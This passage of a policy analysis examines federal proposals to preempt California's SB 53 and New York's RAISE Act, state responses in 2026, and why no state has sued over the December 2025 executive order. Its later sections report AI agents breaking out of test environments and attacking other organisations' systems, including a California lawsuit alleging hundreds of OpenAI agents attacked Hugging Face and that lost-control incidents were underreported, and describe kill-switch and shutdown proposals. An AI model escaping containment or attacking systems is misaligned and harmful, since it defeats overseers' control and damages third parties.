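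That wording will matter even if the federal law sets only a floor, meaning a minimum that states can exceed. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court found that a federal car-safety standard overrode a state-law claim, even though the statute had a clause preserving such claims. The standard had deliberately given carmakers a choice of safety equipment, and the claim would have taken that choice away. If Congress wants states to be able to demand more detailed frameworks or faster reports, it should say so expressly.

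| Proposal | Limit on state laws | Duration | Federal duties for frontier developers | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No enforcement of AI-specific laws | Ten years | None | Suspended |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No state regulation of AI development | Not specified | No comparable disclosure duty | Main duties probably displaced |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No laws specifically regulating model development | Three years | Yes, for three years | Mostly suspended |
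| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No "new" duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports | Permanent | Yes | Main duties probably displaced |
| Trahan's revisions, November 2026 | Federal rules as a floor | Not applicable | Yes | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Federal rules as a floor | Not applicable | Yes | Kept |

### The case for one national rule

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act mostly argue against having a patchwork of state laws. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill's uniform standards as an alternative to fifty sets of rules. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out a similar argument, that consistent standards support innovation. The argument is weak for two laws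 as alike as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it gets stronger as more states pass their own. Illinois already requires outside audits, which California and New York do not.

Bullock makes the better argument that the federal government could regulate frontier AI properly. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and he sees no realistic way for California to demand more. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards by rule and license auditors, so that companies could not shop around for the most lenient one. He also thinks the federal government needs to start building the expertise to do this now, because it cannot acquire it in the middle of a crisis.

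But this argument for a federal law would hold just as well if the state laws stayed in force. The reason to give them up is political, since Obernolte wanted preemption and Trahan accepted it to get a federal safety regime with Republican support. Bullock would accept narrow preemption that replaced state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting with equivalent federal ones. He argued for this before the FRONTIER Act appeared, and the bill comes fairly close to it. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower preemption in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the FTC's attempt to override state laws, also endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

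### The case for a floor

Jacobs, a Democrat, argues that states should be free to adopt stronger protections for their residents. Maloy, a Republican, also supports this and wants to leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". State attorneys general have also pressed Congress to preserve that freedom.

The main worry about a federal ceiling is that it could freeze the rules of 2026 while the technology changes. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has. If models became more dangerous in 2028, a state could respond within a legislative session, while a permanent federal ceiling would stay until Congress agreed to change it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department update the required contents of frameworks, which helps, but the department may not lower the thresholds for coverage, only raise them, even if cheaper training methods let smaller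 companies build dangerous models.

A federal ceiling also makes everyone depend on the officials who administer it. Bullock points out that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Trahan's office said in June that state attorneys general would share enforcement, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". Shared enforcement protects against a Justice Department that refuses to sue, but it does less about a Commerce Department that writes weak rules, because the states would be enforcing those same rules. The FRONTIER Act's verification section also bars a state from suing a developer over a violation while the federal Attorney General is already suing over it.

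Under a federal floor, developers would have to deal with federal, California and New York officials over the same incident unless the states accepted the federal report, which both laws allow them to do. This burden seems modest for a handful of very large companies, and it would be reasonable to accept it at least until the federal system had been shown to work.

### Where the developers stand

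The largest developers agree that they would prefer a national standard. They disagree about what Congress should offer in return for overriding the states.

OpenAI proposed to the White House in March 2025 that companies working voluntarily with the federal government be shielded from state rules on frontier model security. In the same consultation, Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws affecting frontier models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm a16z have since funded Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns for a national framework. Meta has funded groups supporting state candidates who favour the AI industry.

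Anthropic opposed the 2025 moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a ten-year ban too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard that could eventually supersede state laws. When the company endorsed SB 53 that September, it said that frontier safety was best handled federally but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington acted. In February 2026, it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that opposes preemption without strong federal safeguards.

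All of these positions predate the Obernolte-Trahan bills, so they indicate what the companies want in principle but not which text they would accept. A federal ceiling modelled on SB 53 would give both camps much of what they have asked for, while a floor would give OpenAI and Google little of what they wanted.

### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 3 November 2026 elections and take control in January. They will decide which bills get hearings and votes, so a moratorium like the one proposed in 2025 has almost no chance in the new Congress.

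A narrower form of preemption is still possible. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six original sponsors are Democrats, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which requires Republican support. Trump can also veto any bill, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. He would find it hard to accept a bill that imposed new federal duties on developers but left every state law in place, because he has said he wants a single national framework. Democrats could therefore block a bill that barred stricter state laws, but they could not on their own enact federal minimums that states were free to exceed. Trahan's revisions came 16 days after the election, which suggests that her side saw less need to concede preemption, though she may have had other reasons.

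If the parties cannot agree on a bill, SB 53 and the RAISE Act stay in force. Deadlock therefore favors California and New York, because the administration needs a new law to override theirs.

Republicans keep their majorities only until 3 January 2027. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. The annual defence bill is the most likely vehicle for a late attempt to override state AI laws. As of early December, it was not known to contain a clause doing so, though negotiators could still add one before the final vote. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect, expires and must start again in the new Congress.

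## How California, New York and other states responded in 2026

While Congress debated whether to override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, California and New York kept their laws and began planning stricter ones. Illinois also passed a frontier AI law. As of early December 2026, no state appeared to have sued over the December 2025 order, probably because federal officials had not yet used it to take anything away from a state.

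### California's first reactions

Governor Gavin Newsom attacked the order on the day Trump signed it, accusing Trump and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, of "running a con" (Governor of California, *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*, 2025). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that if the administration tried to enforce the order, "we will see them in court" (Axios, *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*, 2025). GovTech reported that Wiener had already predicted that the task force might target SB 53. Hours before the signing, 20 California lawmakers, including Wiener, had urged the state's members of Congress to resist preemption.

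The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) listed four recent California laws that federal agencies might challenge. The list included the law on training data but not SB 53.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, who would have to bring any lawsuit, was more cautious than Wiener, although he had sued the administration 49 times that year. He promised to "respond as appropriate", according to E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI*. The day after the signing, he said it was too early to decide on legal action, according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025): "We don't sue until there's action that we can take."

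A 2025 statute lets California spend up to $25 million on suing the federal government and defending the state against it. The legislature did not earmark any of the money for AI, but Attorney General Rob Bonta could use it to defend SB 53. By 30 July 2026, his department had received $19.2 million and filed 79 lawsuits, according to the California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill X1-1 Annual Report* (2026). That is about $243,000 per suit, and the department wrote that the money fell well short of its costs.

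SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 as planned, and California has not suspended or weakened it since. The state is not known to have sought a penalty under it. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of incident reports, which should give outsiders some idea of how much developers have been reporting.

Newsom's first new AI measure after Trump's order was about state purchasing. On 30 March, he told officials to plan a process for vetting AI suppliers on their safeguards against illegal content, bias and civil rights violations. His order also lets California separate its approval of suppliers from the federal government's, according to the Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026). Newsom said he was responding to the administration's moves to limit state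 regulation (CBS News' *California imposes new AI regulations on businesses*). His measure was fairly safe from federal preemption, because Trump's order told White House advisers not to ask Congress to preempt state rules on a state's own purchase of AI.

### New York prepares to enforce the RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order. She had already agreed with legislators to replace much of the text, and they passed the changes in March 2026. The changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

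Hochul then began setting up the offices that will enforce the law. One of them, created by the Act within the Department of Financial Services, is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On 21 September, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company. At the same event she called Trump's approach to AI an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions", according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

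DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to file. A week after the portal opened, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit will also help other investigators and draft policy proposals. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, will lead it (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

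Both offices are starting small. James was still hiring for the ASSET Unit in mid-November, and DIGIT had gained its first full-time employee only about three months before the law's start date. The Act funds DIGIT by charging large developers for the cost of supervising them, so withholding federal grants would not directly cut the office's budget.

James has also partly made up for the Act's lack of whistleblower protections. In September, her office publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development, as Spangler reported. The portal does not add any legal protection against being fired for reporting.

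### Whether matching California answered the patchwork charge

When Hochul announced that she had signed the Act, she presented its alignment with California's law as an advantage, saying it built on California's framework and gave the country's leading technology states a common benchmark. The alignment also works as a legal defence, because a developer can comply with both laws at once, though Hochul did not describe it that way and no official in either state is known to have done so.

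Fear of the order probably does not explain why Hochul copied California's law. Before the order, she had said that different rules in different states were not a model for encouraging innovation, so she seems to have shared some of the industry's concern. Copying California's law would also have been an odd way to placate the White House, because the draft order that leaked in November 2025 criticised that law by name.

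In September 2026, six months after Hochul signed the amendment aligning New York's law with California's, the White House still objected. An official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine innovation, and also said that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". Aligning the two laws addresses the first complaint but slightly strengthens the second, because a standard that both states enforce is more likely to become the national one.

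### Stricter plans in both states

Newsom changed his position the most. In 2024, he vetoed a bill that would have required developers to build in a "kill switch", a way to shut a model down in an emergency. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one. He also asked them how to make developers have outside experts evaluate their models and verify the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and how to extend incident reporting to more cases of lost control.

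*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) attributes the change to public alarm. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems, and a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could kill everyone. Newsom, whom many expect to run for president in 2028, also had political reasons to contrast himself with Trump.

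The agencies published their recommendations on 18 November, with advice from four outside experts. They want the state, not the companies, to set baseline safety standards, and the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) defines this as an AI model designing its own successor without human input.

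Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days, and that SB 53's whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. Officials might assign auditors to companies, so that auditors would not have to please the clients who hire them. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

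California had already laid some of the groundwork for auditing. Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, months before Trump's order. An analysis of SB 813 for a California State Assembly committee cited growing support among federal policymakers, companies and other states as a reason to require independent evaluation.

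State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced New York's version, which they call the RAISE Act 2.0, at the end of October. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, which would bring in well-funded developers that have not yet released a product (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*). Penalties could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*.

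| | California's recommendations | RAISE Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent reports to the state | Critical safety incidents within 48 hours | Significant increases in risk or research automation within 72 hours |
| Outside assessment | By auditors the state licenses | By examiners the state licenses |
| AI used to develop AI | Companies disclose the computing power used; the state could cap the practice | Quarterly reports; DIGIT could limit computing power |
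| Dangerous models | The state could order a shutdown | The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activity |
| Status in early December 2026 | Recommendations | Bill in a Senate committee |

Neither plan is close to becoming law. California's legislature returns on 7 December, and Newsom leaves office in January. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with legislators to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". In New York, bills expire at the end of the two-year session, so Gounardes and Wright will have to reintroduce theirs in January. Hochul has said the state could look into a kill switch but does not appear to have endorsed the bill.

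These plans would also change the legal argument. A shutdown order or a limit on computing power would raise fewer free-speech problems than a duty to publish a framework. But it could force a developer to delay or withdraw a product nationwide, which would give challengers under the dormant Commerce Clause the kind of evidence they now lack. The FRONTIER Act would block the new auditing duties but perhaps not a cap on automated research.

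The two states' rules could also diverge again. Different reporting deadlines would be manageable, but differences between the states' own safety standards or auditor licences would be harder to reconcile.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, without waiting for a stronger law, Bonta sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint alleges that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform over roughly two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)). OpenAI has said it is strengthening its safeguards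 and that the incident did not affect customer data or its services. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Xinhua's account of the complaint does not mention SB 53, perhaps because that law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so the attack could count only as deception by a model, and California would have to show that the category's exception for some tests does not apply. In his September order, Newsom asked how to widen the definition to cover incidents like this one.

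The general laws carry smaller penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities. If a court counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misled customer separately. Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from them.

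Suing under a law that applies to everyone has an advantage for a state worried about federal preemption, because Trump's order targets state AI laws and the moratorium the House passed in 2025 exempted general laws. If SB 53 were overridden, California could still bring a case like this one, although it might have more trouble learning what had happened without the reports SB 53 requires.

### Illinois and the attorneys general

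Illinois passed its frontier law, SB 315, with almost unanimous support from both parties. It resembles the California and New York laws but also requires an independent auditor to check whether a developer is following its own policies. The sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, was unimpressed by Trump's order. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she said in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). That Associated Press story was published in June, while the bill awaited Governor JB Pritzker's decision. By October, the American Enterprise Institute listed it as enacted. The law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

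A December report by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned of increasingly fragmented state rules and cited the Illinois audits as an example (CCIA (2026)). A company could still hire one auditor and publish one framework for all three states.

State attorneys general also appealed to Congress. In late 2025, 36 of them wrote to oppose adding a preemption clause to the annual defence bill, and 280 state lawmakers sent their own letter, according to Governing. On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general wrote to the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate. They asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately, without preempting state laws, and to let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

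Fewer attorneys general signed the second letter, in September, but they wanted a new federal regime as well as opposing preemption. Even an attorney general who dislikes AI regulation can oppose preemption, on the grounds that states should decide for themselves. The September letter gives a federal floor some Republican support and makes it harder to portray resistance to preemption as a project of Democratic governors.

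### Why no state has sued over the order

State officials predicted a lawsuit over the order almost as soon as Trump signed it, but no one seems to have filed one. The Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Ongoing court cases and litigation* tracks suits between the states and the administration, and none of its ten newest entries, filed between 30 September and 31 October 2026, concerns the AI order. Press coverage has not reported one either.

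The main obstacle is that a federal court will not hear a case unless the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury or is about to. Judges also dismiss a case as unripe if it depends on events that may never happen. In *Trump v. New York* (2020), a close precedent, Trump had told the Commerce Secretary to help him exclude immigrants without legal status from the population count used to divide seats in the House. New York and other states sued before he had done it, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as "riddled with contingencies and speculation".

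The December 2025 order has the same weakness as a target, because California cannot lose broadband money until Commerce lists one of its laws.

In response, states would cite *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), in which the Ninth Circuit let local governments challenge an order on immigration grants before they had lost any money. The court also refused to uphold that order just because it told officials to act consistently with the law. The AI order contains similar limits. But the immigration order was plainly meant to punish places like San Francisco, and federal officials had threatened to enforce it. No federal official is known to have told California or New York that it will lose a grant because of its frontier law.

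Some executive orders are specific enough for states to challenge immediately. In March 2025, Trump ordered changes to how states run elections, including a requirement for proof of citizenship. California led a lawsuit against the order itself and won an injunction that June, according to the California Department of Justice. The elections order would have changed what state election officials had to do, while the AI order gives instructions only to federal officials.

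The states' prospects would improve as the agencies acted:

| Federal step | Position in early December 2026 | Would a state's suit be ripe? |
|---|---|---|
| The order itself | Signed December 2025 | Probably not |
| Commerce lists a state's frontier law | Not known to have happened | Doubtful if no money is yet at stake |
| NTIA disqualifies listed states from funds | Not known to have happened | Very probably, for a listed state |
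| An agency offers a grant only if the state stops enforcing its law | Not known to have happened | Yes |
| FCC adopts a rule that preempts state law | Not known to have started | Yes |
| FTC adopts its policy statement | Proposed July 2026 | Doubtful, since it binds nobody |

A Justice Department lawsuit would make the question unnecessary, because the state could raise its arguments as a defendant.

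California would probably sue quickly once it had a concrete federal action to challenge. On 5 January 2026, the administration froze more than $10 billion in childcare and family assistance for five states, including California and New York. California sued on 8 January and won a temporary restraining order the next day. Until then, Bonta has little reason to challenge the AI order. If a court dismissed the case as unripe, the order would stand and the administration could present the dismissal as a victory.

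### Whether federal pressure changed what states did

Federal pressure seems to have had little effect on frontier AI laws. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them, according to the policy director of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by ABC News. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also says that states kept enacting AI laws despite the administration's approach.

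Federal pressure may have deterred legislators from writing some bills, which bill counts would not show. State lawmakers did move from broad AI regulation to narrower measures, but the Associated Press attributes this to governors who had vetoed or blocked earlier bills as too hard on the industry. Newsom's best-known veto came in 2024, before Trump returned to office. Colorado is the strongest case for federal influence, since it replaced its AI Act weeks after the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against it, though the governor had wanted changes for two years.

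In New York, lobbying and Hochul's own views explain the weaker text better than Trump's order does. The rewrite removed the release ban that the venture capital firm a16z had attacked, and it also fit Hochul's wish for consistent rules. The two influences are hard to separate, because a governor who worries about driving companies away will listen when they threaten to leave. Federal pressure may have made the compromise easier to defend, but companies had objected to the original bill from the start, and legislators had passed it six months before the order.

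Newsom rejected the kill switch in 2024, when no federal order threatened California, and revived it in 2026 despite such a threat. If the threat had deterred him, he should have become more cautious. The AI incidents of 2026 better explain the timing of his reversal. They also weakened the industry's opposition, since several AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, were by then calling for a slowdown. Anthropic welcomed parts of California's November recommendations.

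The lack of federal rules probably influenced the states more than the threat to override their laws. Newsom and Hochul both justified their plans by pointing to Trump's failure to regulate. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fox-Sowell that the lack of federal policy, the incidents and growing public concern had all increased the pressure on states to act.

Defying Trump can also be popular for a Democratic governor, which weakens a threat that has so far cost neither state any money. Officials in Republican-led states have more to lose from a quarrel with the White House, so the order may have discouraged some of them, an effect that would not show up in California, New York or Illinois.
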